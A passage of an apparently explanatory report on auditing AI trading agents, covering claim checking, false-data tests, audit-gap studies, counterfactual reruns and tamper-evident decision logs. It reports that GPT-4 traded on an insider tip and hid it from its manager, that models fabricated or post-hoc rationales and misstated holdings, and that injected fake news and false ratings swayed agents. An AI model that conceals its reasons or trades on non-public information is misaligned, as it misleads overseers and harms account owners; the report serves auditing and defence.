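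A checker could score fairly well on PHANTOM just by distrusting long answers. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond Binary Detection* that PHANTOM's false answers averaged 76.5 words and its correct ones 35.0. They then generated nine types of false answer and tested a model as a checker. It missed between 5.3% and 46.8% of the false answers, depending on the type. A revised version of the checker raised overall accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%, but its instructions let it compare each answer with the correct one, and an auditor who already had the correct answer would have little need for a checker.

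The checker in that test caught small edits more reliably than large rewrites. FinGround's checker seems weaker on small errors, as it caught only 71.4% of false values within 5% of the true one. The results are compatible, because a rewrite can change most of an answer's wording while a numerical error changes a digit or two. Ordinary software can compare two numbers exactly, so it makes sense to have the agent submit its key figures in fixed fields as well as in prose.

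### Guess rates and live data tools

Leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know an answer. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, started with 6,000 factual questions in six fields and lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly. The firm's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. An earlier article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

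These rates exclude the questions a model answers correctly. If one model answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, 20% of its responses are false. Another that answers 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on a fifth of the rest gives false responses 12% of the time. The test's net score, which runs from −100 to 100, rises with correct answers, falls with wrong ones and is unaffected by refusals. The first model would score 40 and the second 28, but an owner whose agent can look facts up may prefer the second because it gives fewer false responses.

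An agent with live data tools also faces a different task. AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, while the agent can request this morning's price. Its error rate for a single figure is roughly

false figures = (lookups that fail × guesses after a failure) + (lookups that succeed × misreadings).

If 2% of lookups fail, the model guesses after half of those failures, and it misreads 1% of the figures it retrieves, about 2% of its figures will be false. With a model that guesses after only 4% of failures, the total falls to about 1.1%. Nearly all the remaining errors are misreadings, which a test of factual memory does not measure. An agent may also behave differently after a failed lookup than after a quiz question, since it can try again or consult another source.

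The chance of at least one error grows with the number of figures in a decision, as it does with the number of decision windows. If a decision uses 20 figures and each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, about 10% of decisions will contain a wrong figure.

LIVEMACE reports a "hallucination-free rate" of 100% for all four models with valid results in its tool test, but Zhao and colleagues counted only requests for nonexistent tools as hallucinations. The average share of valid and effective calls ranged from 67% for Grok-4.20 to 99.8% for GPT-5.4. The remaining calls had invalid inputs, returned errors or nothing, or needlessly repeated an earlier call. When a call returns no data, the model may guess. A language model also rated how well the agents' reasoning followed from what the tools returned, and the averages ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each rating covers a whole decision,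 so an average of 0.90 does not mean that 10% of the claims were false.

### What false data does to an account

The CNMV working paper offers some evidence on whether correcting an agent's data improves its returns. Each month, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk formed portfolios by buying the five shares with the highest scores and selling short the five with the lowest. They compared three ways of obtaining the scores.

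| Method | Average monthly return above the index | Correct predictions of whether a share would beat the index |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Detailed instructions, with 12 measures and fixed weights | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Detailed instructions, with a person correcting errors | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The result for the simple question was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The last two rows give only weak support for human correction, because ten months is a short test and the corrected scores predicted individual shares no better than the uncorrected ones. The reviewers also fixed faulty arithmetic and misread ratios, so the gain, if it is real, does not come from better data alone. Their corrections could also continue after the first trading day of the month, when the portfolios had opened their positions. The rules restricted the reviewers to earlier information,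 but someone who has seen the first price moves may find it hard to ignore them.

TradeTrap is a more direct test. Yan and colleagues tested two agents, an adaptive one that chose its own tools and a procedural one that followed fixed stages. The agents traded about 100 American stocks using past prices from one October, starting with $5,000 and paying no trading costs. The researchers introduced one fault at a time and kept everything else the same.

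| False data | Agent | Return without the fault | Return with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Adaptive | 11.59% | 5.26% |
| Record of past trades | Adaptive | 7.81% | 1.88% |
| Record of past trades | Procedural | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Current holdings | Adaptive | 7.81% | 9.83% |
| Current holdings | Procedural | 0.91% | −61.02% |

The false news stories described crises and breakthroughs that had not happened, while the prices stayed genuine. Real news had raised the adaptive agent's return from 7.81% to 11.59%, but with false news its return fell below 7.81%. At one point the agent had 77% of its account in a single stock, but it had reached 80% with real news, so the concentration came from trading on news in general. The procedural agent earned 5.83% with false news, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign that its fixed stages partly protect it. That conclusion is weak because they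 give no result for the same agent with real news.

The system repeatedly gave the adaptive agent false data showing that it held none of a particular stock, so the agent kept buying it. Its largest position grew from 39% of the account to 63%. The stock rose, and the agent earned more than it would have with correct data, so an owner who looked only at the return would have had no reason to suspect an error.

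The procedural agent received data with the opposite error, which always showed it holding some of the stock. It kept selling shares it no longer had, and because the test allowed short selling, it built up a growing short position while the market rose. Its exposure averaged about 6.5 times its capital. At its lowest point, the account was 92% below its peak.

Yan and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that procedural agents are more vulnerable to false account data, because the two agents received different errors and only one of those errors led to short selling. They also give a single figure for each condition, and identical agents can differ by several percentage points over a month, so the smaller gaps in the table may be partly chance. The 61% loss is more convincing because each step that led to it is visible. The true record of trades remained intact in a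 separate file throughout, so comparing it with what the agent saw would have exposed the error before most of the damage occurred.

False prices can also lead an agent to misstate its holdings. In another test, reported prices for Microsoft and Apple fell by about 60%. The adaptive agent bought both stocks, then sold everything the next day when the reported prices recovered. The day after that, it incorrectly counted nine Apple shares among its holdings and did nothing, even though nobody had altered its account data. In LIVEMACE, an ordinary platform delay caused a similar error about holdings, which started Gemini's repeated trades.

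Ren and colleagues report that in *Adversarial News*, manipulating headlines on a single day was enough to lower annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. They also describe AutoRedTrader, which generated fake financial news; 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. An auditor who examines only unusual trades would therefore miss many of the false stories the agent considered.

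### Checking the claims in a decision

The following procedure combines FinGround's method with checks that a trading account needs. It can run before an order goes out or during a later review.

1. Split the rationale into single claims. "Revenue rose 15% to $42 billion" contains two. Notes from earlier windows count as well if the agent used them.
2. Find each claim in the stored tool responses and documents. The agent's own citation is only a pointer, since models sometimes cite documents that do not exist or misread real ones, as Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk warn.
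3. Compare the company, the measure, the unit and the period. One chatbot in the CNMV study combined debt in dollars with a market value in euros, and both numbers were real.
4. Check when the source became available. A decision at 14:00 cannot have used results that the company published at 16:05.
5. Recalculate every derived figure from its sources. FinGround has templates for 47 financial formulas and allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding.
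6. Compare the agent's positions, cash and open orders with the broker's records, both before it decides and after its orders fill.

Companies sometimes revise published figures, which complicates the fourth step. FinGround uses the most recent filing when two disagree. That suits a question asked today, but in an audit it could make a correct decision look faulty. The auditor should compare the claim with the filing available when the agent made its decision.

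Software that enforces limits should use exact values, without the rounding allowance. A position of 15.05% of the account is within 0.5% of 15%, but it still breaks a 15% limit.

Each claim then receives one of three verdicts: the evidence supports it, contradicts it, or is missing. Guo and colleagues do not count missing evidence as support, and a trading system should do the same. It could block an order if a figure that determines the order's direction or size lacks support. For less important claims, it could just record the problem, so that an unsupported remark about a company's history does not stop a sound trade.

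Automatic correction is riskier than blocking. When FinGround rewrote failed claims, 4.1% of the rewrites introduced a new error. If the agent has already decided, rewriting its rationale would also hide the false figure that led to the trade. The system should keep the original text and let the agent decide again with the correct data.

Checking every decision is practical for an agent that trades a few times a day. FinGround's smaller version costs about $0.003 per question and completes 95% of questions within 3.8 seconds. In a four-week trial with 24 financial analysts, it handled 1,847 questions, and the analysts reported 27 errors it had missed. More than half were in calculated figures, mostly because the system had not retrieved the numbers needed for the calculation. The count excludes any errors the analysts did not notice.

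### An example with a share split

Suppose a company earned $20 per share last year and then splits its stock 10-for-1, turning each old share into ten new ones. The business has not changed, but last year's profit now amounts to $2 per share. After the split, the shares trade at $50.

An agent retrieves a company's share price from today's market data and its earnings per share from last year's annual report. It divides $50 by $20, gets a price-to-earnings ratio of 2.5, and buys because the shares look extremely cheap. The correct earnings figure is $2 per share, which gives a ratio of 25.

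This mistake passes most of the checks. Both figures are real, belong to the right company and come from sources that were available. Both are in dollars per share, and recalculating 50 / 20 gives 2.5. The reviewer finds the error only by asking which shares each figure refers to. A claim about earnings per share should include the date of its share count, and the system should adjust the figure for any split since then.

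Company totals provide a second check because a split does not change them. If the company had 10 million shares before the split, it earned 10 million × $20 = $200 million. It now has 100 million shares worth $50 each, or $5 billion in total. Dividing $5 billion by $200 million again gives 25.

The same split can also make the agent's record of its holdings out of date. Suppose its notes record a purchase of 100 shares at $500. The broker now shows 1,000 shares at $50, so the holding is still worth $50,000. An agent that relies on its notes would value 100 shares at the new price, get $5,000, and may sell to limit a 90% loss that never occurred. Comparing its share count with the broker's before each decision would prevent this error.

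### What these checks miss

An agent's claim can match its source and still be wrong, for example when a data vendor publishes an incorrect figure. For important figures, the reviewer can compare the vendor's data with the company's own filing. Checking the original source helps less with opinions, because confirming that a real analyst issued a rating does not show that the rating is sound. Ren and colleagues report that the study *Fin-Bias* found that models largely copy whatever analyst rating appears in a report, even a fake one.

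The most serious gap in checking a rationale's claims is that it misses omitted facts. For example, an agent might buy a company's shares because profit rose by 20%, without mentioning that the company announced the same morning that it would issue many new shares. If the profit figure is correct, every claim in the rationale still passes. Reviewers in AStockArena also found rationales that left out important facts.

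A partial remedy is to list in advance the facts the agent must consider before every purchase, such as the company's debt, next earnings date, planned share issues and recent announcements. Software can then check whether the agent requested each of them. The list cannot include events that nobody anticipated, so a person still needs to read the available news for a sample of decisions before seeing the agent's rationale.

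A log of requests also doesn't prove that the agent read everything it requested. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found that a chatbot sometimes read only a small part of an attached document and did not always disclose this. The log can show that an agent opened a 200-page annual report even if the agent never processed the page on the company's debts. The system should therefore store the exact passages that reached the model, so that a reviewer can check whether the model received a fact it omitted.

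## Testing the agent's stated reasons

An agent can write a rationale with correct figures and no missing facts, yet have bought the shares for a different reason. Reviewers therefore need to test separately whether the figures are correct, whether any facts are missing, and whether the stated reason is the one that led to the purchase.

| Test | Question | What the reviewer compares |
|---|---|---|
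| Match | Does the rationale describe the trade the agent made? | The rationale with the order, the fill and the account |
| Evidence support | Does material available at the time bear out the claims? | The rationale with the stored news, filings and prices |
| Faithfulness | Did the stated reasons produce the decision? | The agent's decisions with and without those reasons |

Suppose an agent reads a report in which an analyst rates a company a "buy" and mentions that its revenue rose 15%. The agent buys 1,000 shares and writes that it did so because of the revenue growth. The order was for 1,000 shares and the revenue figure is correct, so the rationale passes the tests for match and evidence support. But the agent may have bought because of the analyst's rating and added the revenue figure as a justification. The order, the fill and the stored report would be the same either way, so comparing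 the rationale with them cannot show whether the agent acted on the revenue growth or the rating.

The difference affects what the agent does next. An owner who believes the stated reason expects the agent to reconsider when revenue stops growing, but the agent may hold the shares until the analyst changes the rating.

### Eight checks on each trade

AStockArena, the simulation in which 13 models traded ten Chinese stocks, applied the tests for match and evidence support. In each of the 246 windows, the model had to report its trades, sources and reasons. Liu and colleagues then worked out what the model had traded from changes in its shareholdings and its fill records, because the executed trades could differ from both the report and the order.

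The researchers ran eight checks. The last column gives the share of trading points with a gap, pooled from the rates for each model. A trading point is a window with at least one trade that the researchers reviewed. The 1,070 trading points contained 1,384 trades.

| Check | What counts as a gap | Trading points |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model left no valid report | 1% |
| Reported quantity | The report describes a different trade from the one in the account | 8% |
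| Requested quantity | The order differs from the change in the account | 7% |
| Confirmed quantity | The simulator's reply differs from the change in the account | 5% |
| Citations | The model invented or distorted a source, or the source contradicts the rationale or the trade | 34% |
| Key facts | The report omits an important fact or deals with only part of it | 50% |
| Account statements | The report misstates positions, costs, profits or cash | 15% |
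| Continuity | Nothing fully explains the change from the model's previous trade in the same stock | 9% |

The check for key facts guarded against hindsight. Before opening the model's report, reviewers fixed a list of the important facts in the archived material, without seeing the direction of the trade or later prices. A report that reached a different view of the stock from the reviewers' could still pass by acknowledging an unfavourable fact and explaining why the trade still made sense.

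An audit gap is a confirmed defect or a check that the archived records cannot settle. Liu and colleagues found at least one gap at 781 trading points, or 73%. Of these, 751 had a confirmed defect, so counting unsettled checks as gaps makes little difference to the figure. Most of the gaps concerned evidence, and 67% of the points had an evidence gap. The two evidence checks flagged mostly different trades, so a reviewer who checked only the citations would have missed almost half of the points with an evidence gap.

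| Model | Return | Any gap | Evidence gap | Execution gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.8% | 68% | 65% | 2% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 8.5% | 85% | 75% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.0% | 91% | 77% | 12% |
| Qwen3 Max | 5.5% | 59% | 56% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.4% | 52% | 49% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.6% | 76% | 69% | 12% |

Across the 12 models that traded, the correlation between return and gap rate is about 0.2, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return, 10.84%, and had gaps at 68% of its trading points. GPT-5.2 had the lowest gap rate and lost money.

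The 73% figure does not measure how many trades were bad. A purchase may be sensible even if the report fails to mention a fall in exports, and a trading point can fail on any of eight checks. Liu and colleagues do not compare the models with human traders, whose notes might do badly on the same checks. Each model ran only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

A model can also lower its gap rate by writing less. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a checkable statement about its account in 97% of its trades, while GLM 4.7 Flash did so in 37%. Haiku had account errors at 49% of trading points, compared with 30% for GLM, but a smaller share of its statements had a gap (43%, compared with 56% for GLM). A reviewer should therefore divide the errors by the number of checkable statements, and report separately how often the agent makes one.

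Newer models seem to make far fewer bookkeeping errors. Liu and colleagues later ran GPT-6 Sol through the same 246 windows and found no execution or account errors in its 96 trades. But 41 of the trades had evidence gaps, 36 of them confirmed. In a smaller test of ten windows each, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also made no execution or account errors. GPT-6 Astra had evidence gaps in two windows and GPT-5.6 Sol in five.

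Checking an agent's reasons one stock at a time can miss a problem with the whole portfolio. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, models divided an account among 51 American stocks. One model put large amounts into pairs of stocks that moved closely together and justified each holding with facts about that company. Both justifications can be well supported even though the two holdings expose the account to nearly the same risk.

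### Do trades with audit gaps lose money?

If poorly supported trades lose money, an owner could raise returns by blocking them. Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting the flagged trades from each account's history. They kept the other trades at their original times and target quantities, as far as the new cash and holdings allowed, and recalculated the result. Before any deletions, the 12 models had an average return of 3.95%.

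They then deleted the same number of purchases and sales at random, 1,000 times. The table gives the average change in return, in percentage points.

| Reason for deletion | Trades deleted | Change | Average change with random deletion | Central 95% of random results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution gap | 132 | +3.7 | +1.8 | −1.4 to +5.4 |
| Evidence gap | 849 | +8.9 | +5.3 | −0.1 to +11.3 |
| Account or continuity gap | 225 | +6.1 | +4.1 | +0.1 to +8.3 |
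| Any gap | 948 | +7.7 | +4.9 | −0.9 to +11.1 |

Deleting trades with evidence gaps more than tripled the average return. However, deleting trades at random also raised it, and every gain from the audit falls within the central 95% of the random results. Random deletion probably helped because about two thirds of the deleted trades were sales, so the accounts kept more shares, some of which were rising.

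The result for risk is slightly stronger. When the researchers deleted trades with evidence gaps, the Sharpe ratio and two related measures improved by more than in the central 95% of random deletions. Of the three, only the Calmar ratio remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. This ratio divides the annualized return by the maximum drawdown, so over 82 days it can depend on a single bad week. The result justifies a test on new data but not yet a rule for blocking trades.

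The effect also varied widely between accounts. Deleting the trades with evidence gaps cut Claude Opus 4.5's return from 10.84% to 2.04% and raised GPT-6 Sol's from 4.85% to 38.28%. However, 28 of GPT-6 Sol's 41 deleted trades were sales, and the changed account could not carry out 22 of the remaining orders. When the researchers deleted only the 36 trades with confirmed gaps, its return rose by 23.9 percentage points. The main effect of the deletions was to keep the account's holding in Montage Technology, a chip company whose share price rose. That holding contributed 28.5 points, more than the entire gain.

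### Did the stated reasons produce the trade?

AStockArena did not test faithfulness. To do so, researchers need to know or control what influenced the decision.

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play a trading agent at a fictional firm under pressure to perform, and gave it an insider tip about an unannounced merger. According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 used the tip in most runs and usually concealed this in its reports to the manager. Nothing in the prompt told it to lie. The firmest instruction against illegal trading made such trades very rare but did not eliminate them.

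GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The method is still useful because the researchers planted the tip and could check whether the report disclosed it. *When Agents Collude* (2026) grades reports in a similar scenario as honest only if they mention the non-public information. This is a sensible rule for auditors too, since a report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true.

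In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) repeated part of the scenario with two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. After the trade, the prompt asked whether the agent had received non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer before it answered. This preference was stronger when the manager did not know about the tip than when she did, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen.

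The differences were much larger with positively framed questions (59 and 25 points) than with negatively framed ones (8 points and 1 point). Neither model is a leading commercial system, so the experiment does not show how often an agent running on such a system would hide a tip.

Shkolnikov also argues that the 2023 experiment did not prove an intention to deceive, because the prompt supplied the role and the pressure, and random sampling can produce a low-probability answer. These are fair objections to claims about motive, but an auditor is concerned with whether the report misleads the manager, and a report that omits the tip does so whatever the cause. Sampling still matters in practice because a single false report may be rare, and only repeated runs can show how common such reports are.

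In another experiment, Shkolnikov told the models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When the models later had to name their choice, their answers were spread across all ten options, so they had not settled on one earlier. Once a choice appeared in the conversation, the models stuck to it about 99% of the time and wrote explanations that justified it.

If someone asked a trading agent in June why it bought a stock in March, it could find the purchase in its records and write a plausible reason for it. A rationale written before the order is better evidence, although it may still be incomplete.

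Agents' judgements of their own conduct may be equally unreliable. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of Llama 3.3 agents that shared the results of repeated risky choices. How the agents divided credit and blame had little connection with how much they had compromised, and the researchers caution against relying on such self-reports for oversight.

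**Stated and measured influence.** AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested four small open models on three financial tasks, such as predicting which companies would go bankrupt. They measured the effect of each input with a method called SHAP, which reruns a model with different combinations of inputs and averages the changes:

contribution of an input = average of (prediction with the input − prediction without it).

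Suppose that adding a company's debt to the inputs raises the predicted chance of bankruptcy from 10% to 16% if the model has no profit figure, and from 20% to 22% if it has one. Debt then contributes an average of 4 percentage points.

AlMarri and colleagues also asked the models whether each input would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. When the models had to explain their answers, the stated direction matched the measured one for 29% to 57% of inputs, depending on the model. Random guessing would match about a third of the time. The researchers suggest that the models were reacting to words in the inputs' names, such as "profit" or "liabilities".

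This is evidence that small models describe their own tendencies poorly. It is weaker evidence about trading rationales, because the models were given only the name of each input when asked to explain its effect, and were not asked to justify a particular decision.

**False analyst ratings.** *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) asked models to rate companies after reading analysts' reports. Each of the 8,868 reports had three versions that differed only in the first sentence, which gave the analyst's rating, gave a false rating, or was removed.

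GPT-5 gave the same rating as the false sentence in 33.5% of reports. Coincidence can explain these matches in at most 12.6% of reports, because that is how often GPT-5 disagreed with the real analyst when the text contained no rating. The false sentence therefore changed its answer in at least a fifth of the reports. Other models adopted the false rating in 11% to 60% of reports, averaging about 38%. Models can clearly be influenced this way, but most adopted the false rating in fewer than half of the reports.

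The models also had to give reasons for their ratings, but the main results do not report whether those reasons mentioned the analyst. The study therefore shows that a single sentence can change a decision, but it does not measure how often models conceal that sentence's effect.

### How much the written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can differ from the final rationale. In Alpha Arena, the contest with real money, models gave a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan with each trade. Ren and colleagues report that in one test, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. One case does not show how common this is, but a firm should know whether it has stored the full reasoning, a summary or only the final justification.

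Training can also make the written reasoning less reliable. Some trading models learn from rewards based on investment results, and Ren and colleagues point out that these rewards also shape the written reasoning. The model learns to write whatever tends to come before a good score, which may not accurately explain its decision.

An agent can state its reasons faithfully and still behave badly. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, a study of price-setting agents described by Ren and colleagues, the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

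A reviewer can also look for warning signs that do not depend on text. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* includes runs in which the models returned only their proposed portfolio weights, without a rationale. Removing the rationales could eliminate a warning sign that had appeared in them before large losses, but signals based on the proposed positions remained informative.

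### Changing one input and rerunning the decision

Rationales are still worth collecting because reviewers can check the claims in them. Liu and colleagues could find misread forecasts and omitted losses only because the models had to write reports. Reviewers can also use a rationale to decide which inputs to test first, which saves time when a window contains hundreds of news items and figures.

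The test is to change one input, rerun the decision and see whether the trade changes. For the invented NVIDIA trade described earlier, Ren and colleagues suggest running the Day 5 decision with and without the false headline. The purchase based on 15% revenue growth and an analyst's rating shows how a full test would work.

1. Restore the positions, cash, notes and data from the original window, as in any replay.
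2. Write down the expected result. If revenue growth drove the purchase, the agent should buy less often when there is no growth.
3. Change the growth rate from 15% to zero wherever it appears, including in headlines, stored notes and ratios calculated from revenue. Otherwise the agent may react to the contradiction instead of the new figure.
4. Prepare a control version that has different wording but the same facts. Nof1, the organizer of Alpha Arena, reported that models were sensitive to small changes in the prompt, as *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) notes, so some trades may change for no good reason.
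5. Prepare another version without an input that the rationale does not mention but that could have mattered, here the analyst's rating.
6. Run every version the same number of times and compare how often the agent buys.

Suppose the results are as follows.

| Version | Purchases in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| Same facts, different wording | 17 |
| No revenue growth | 12 |
| No analyst's rating | 5 |

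The effect of an input is the difference from the control version. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs with a purchase and n is the number of runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

Removing the analyst's rating lowered the purchase rate by 60 percentage points, with a margin of about 25 points at two standard errors, so the rating clearly mattered even though the agent never mentioned it. Removing the revenue growth lowered the rate by 25 points, with a margin of about 27, so the effect of this stated reason remains uncertain. With 100 runs of each version, the margin for the same 25-point difference would shrink to about 12 points, enough to show that revenue growth also mattered.

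The reviewer should also read the new rationales. Suppose the agent still buys without the revenue growth but now cites the company's low debt, and when the debt is high, it buys and cites the company's new products. The agent may be choosing reasons to fit a decision it would make anyway.

Some published experiments already use this design. *Fin-Bias* applies it to analysts' ratings. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) gives models the same events with the company's name visible and hidden, which tests whether the name influences a decision that the agent attributes to financial results. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* compares real risk reports with placebo reports and with no report. The placebo helps separate the effect of a report's content from the effect of receiving any report.

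An input may be relevant even if changing or removing it leaves the decision the same. If revenue growth and the analyst's rating were each enough to justify the purchase, removing either one would not change the decision, so the reviewer should also remove both together. The model may also use the company's real revenue, learned in training, instead of the altered figure. This is less likely if the real figure was published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

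The test measures how the agent tends to respond to an input, and cannot prove what happened in the original run. If the vendor has changed the model since then, the test measures a different model's tendency. The best time to run it is therefore soon after the trade.

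## Recording enough to reconstruct a decision

A reviewer can rerun a decision only if someone stored the inputs, notes and settings the agent used. An auditor working months later may have nothing but those records, because the vendor may have changed or withdrawn the model. The records alone should let the auditor answer five questions.

1. What information did the agent have?
2. Which model, prompt and settings was it running on?
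3. What reason did it give?
4. Who allowed the order?
5. What did the broker execute?

A decision record is the linked set of entries used to answer these questions for one decision. For example, a fictional account is worth $1,000,000 and has a rule that no stock may exceed 20% of the account's value. On day 12 the agent intends to buy 5,000 shares at $40, for a total of $200,000, exactly 20% of the account. The broker fills only 3,200 shares, but the agent's memory stores a purchase of 5,000.

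### What trading studies record

Ren and colleagues list ten signals that make an agent's behaviour traceable. The table lists them from most to least common in the studies the team reviewed.

| Signal | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | Why the agent says it acted, and how sure it claimed to be |
| Time-stamped inputs | What the decision used, and whether it was available at the time |
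| Model version and configuration | Which model, prompt and settings were running |
| Messages between agents | Which agent in a team passed on a belief or task |
| Evaluation over time | Whether performance and stated confidence hold up as outcomes arrive |
| State and memory | When a belief or position entered memory, and which later decisions read it |
| Order linked to intent | The rationale, mandate check and authorization behind an order |
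| Human intervention | Who approved, overrode or escalated an order |
| External records | What a broker, exchange or blockchain recorded |
| Identical-input replay | Whether the decision repeats |

They then checked which studies record the five elements they consider necessary to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from each order to its intent, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. No study records more than three. Alpha Arena, one of the studies that record three, has the inputs, the reasoning and the order links, but not the model configuration or any human approvals.

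One person did this coding, often from summaries instead of full papers, and Ren and colleagues call it provisional. A single mistake would not overturn the finding, since even the closest studies lack two elements, but a summary could easily omit two elements that the full paper includes. The finding also covers research papers, and researchers had little reason to keep audit records, so it does not show what records trading firms keep.

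The five elements do not include the fill. For day 12, they would show an approved order for 5,000 shares but not that the account received 3,200. Ren and colleagues include the broker's confirmation when they write out a full decision record, and an auditor should always ask for it.

### Ranking the evidence

One entry in a decision record can deserve much more trust than another. Ren and colleagues rank evidence in five levels, shown here from weakest to strongest.

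| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Rationale, stated confidence |
| Internal records | Logs of orders, tool calls and memory |
| Re-performance and stress testing | A replay, or a rerun with one input changed |
| Model inspection | Measurements of activity inside the model |
| External confirmation | Records from a broker, exchange or blockchain |

The level also depends on who can change the record. If an agent can rewrite its own log, Ren and colleagues count the log as the agent's own account, however detailed it is. They recommend at least one source outside the agent's control for every stage of the investment process.

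Ranking evidence works better for single claims than for whole documents. A broker's confirmation is excellent evidence that the account bought 3,200 shares, but it doesn't record why the agent bought them. A replay is fairly good evidence of how the agent tends to decide, but weaker evidence of what happened on day 12.

### What an auditor needs for a verdict

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. The last column applies them to trading.

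| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows an order but not its size |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits a rejected order that the agent changed and resubmitted |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The record lacks the account's value, so nobody can apply a percentage limit |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The record names the agent that placed the order but not the one that supplied the false figure |
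| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Someone could have edited it after a loss |

One missing field can make a rule undecidable, no matter how many other events the log contains. Without the account's value on day 12, an auditor could confirm that the agent ordered $200,000 of shares, but not whether the order broke the 20% limit. Because missing data doesn't prove a violation, the auditor should report the result as "undecidable" and name the missing field.

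Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed log. Nian and colleagues report that over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay exceeded 23.1 milliseconds for 1% of calls. At the median, a decision window with 30 tool calls would take about a quarter of a second longer, which is short compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically needs to respond.

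The cryptography probably accounts for little of this delay. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports that all its checks on a request with one tool call take about 0.17 milliseconds, most of it spent verifying signatures. However, this was measured on only one laptop and without heavy load.

False alarms may be a bigger problem. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If the same rate held for a trading agent and the errors were independent, about 30% of windows with 30 calls would contain at least one false alarm. Someone would have to deal with each false alarm while the market moved.

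### Linking inputs, beliefs and orders

Even with complete logs, an auditor may not be able to tell which belief led to which order. Ren and colleagues therefore propose typed links between records. A belief "is derived from" an input, an order "uses" a belief as context, and a broker's confirmation "validates" a fill.

Suppose the agent wrote the note "orders are growing" on day 9, after reading a company announcement, and retrieved it on day 12. If the announcement turns out to be false, a reviewer can follow the links forward to every trade in which the agent used the note. In the NVIDIA example, the links lead from the altered headline to the purchases on days 3 and 5, but not to an unrelated bond trade on day 4.

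None of the designs that Ren and colleagues reviewed records which beliefs later decisions relied on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' evidence and actions, lists tracing through memory as an open problem.

The record should include how each link was established. A link is observed if the log shows that the software placed the day 9 note in the prompt, declared if the agent's output includes a claim that it relied on the note, and inferred if a reviewer or another program works out the link afterwards. Even an observed link shows only that the model received the note. To find out whether the note affected the decision, a reviewer still has to change the note and rerun the decision.

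**Graphs from claims to evidence.** *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) arranges these links in a graph, so that a reviewer can trace a claim back to its evidence. Ordinary software first copies the agent's messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups them into steps and phases and adds links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

In one demonstration, an agent cleaned a file of air-quality readings and reported the typical daily pattern of pollution. The graph linked the report to its tables and plot, and those to the script that produced them, including a failed first run and its repair. In another, an agent added a function to a Python library, and the graph showed which test had checked which behaviour, whereas the final status showed only that the tests had passed.

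Neither demonstration involved finance or measured whether reviewers found more errors with the graph. Kim and colleagues warn that the groups and links can be incomplete or wrong, because a model infers them. They treat the graph as an aid and keep the original records one click away.

A trading system can avoid much of this guesswork by giving the intent, permission, order and fill the same identifier. Links then need to be inferred only where there is no shared identifier, such as between a sentence in the rationale and a paragraph in a filing.

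### What a hash chain can and cannot show

Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change or delete old ones. A hash chain makes changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text, and changing one digit of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes,

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n),

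where H is the hash function. Suppose someone changes "5,000 shares" to "3,200 shares" in the day 12 memory entry after a loss. The entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one that went into the next entry. A digital signature adds proof of which key signed the entry, and outsiders can check it without access to the firm's system.

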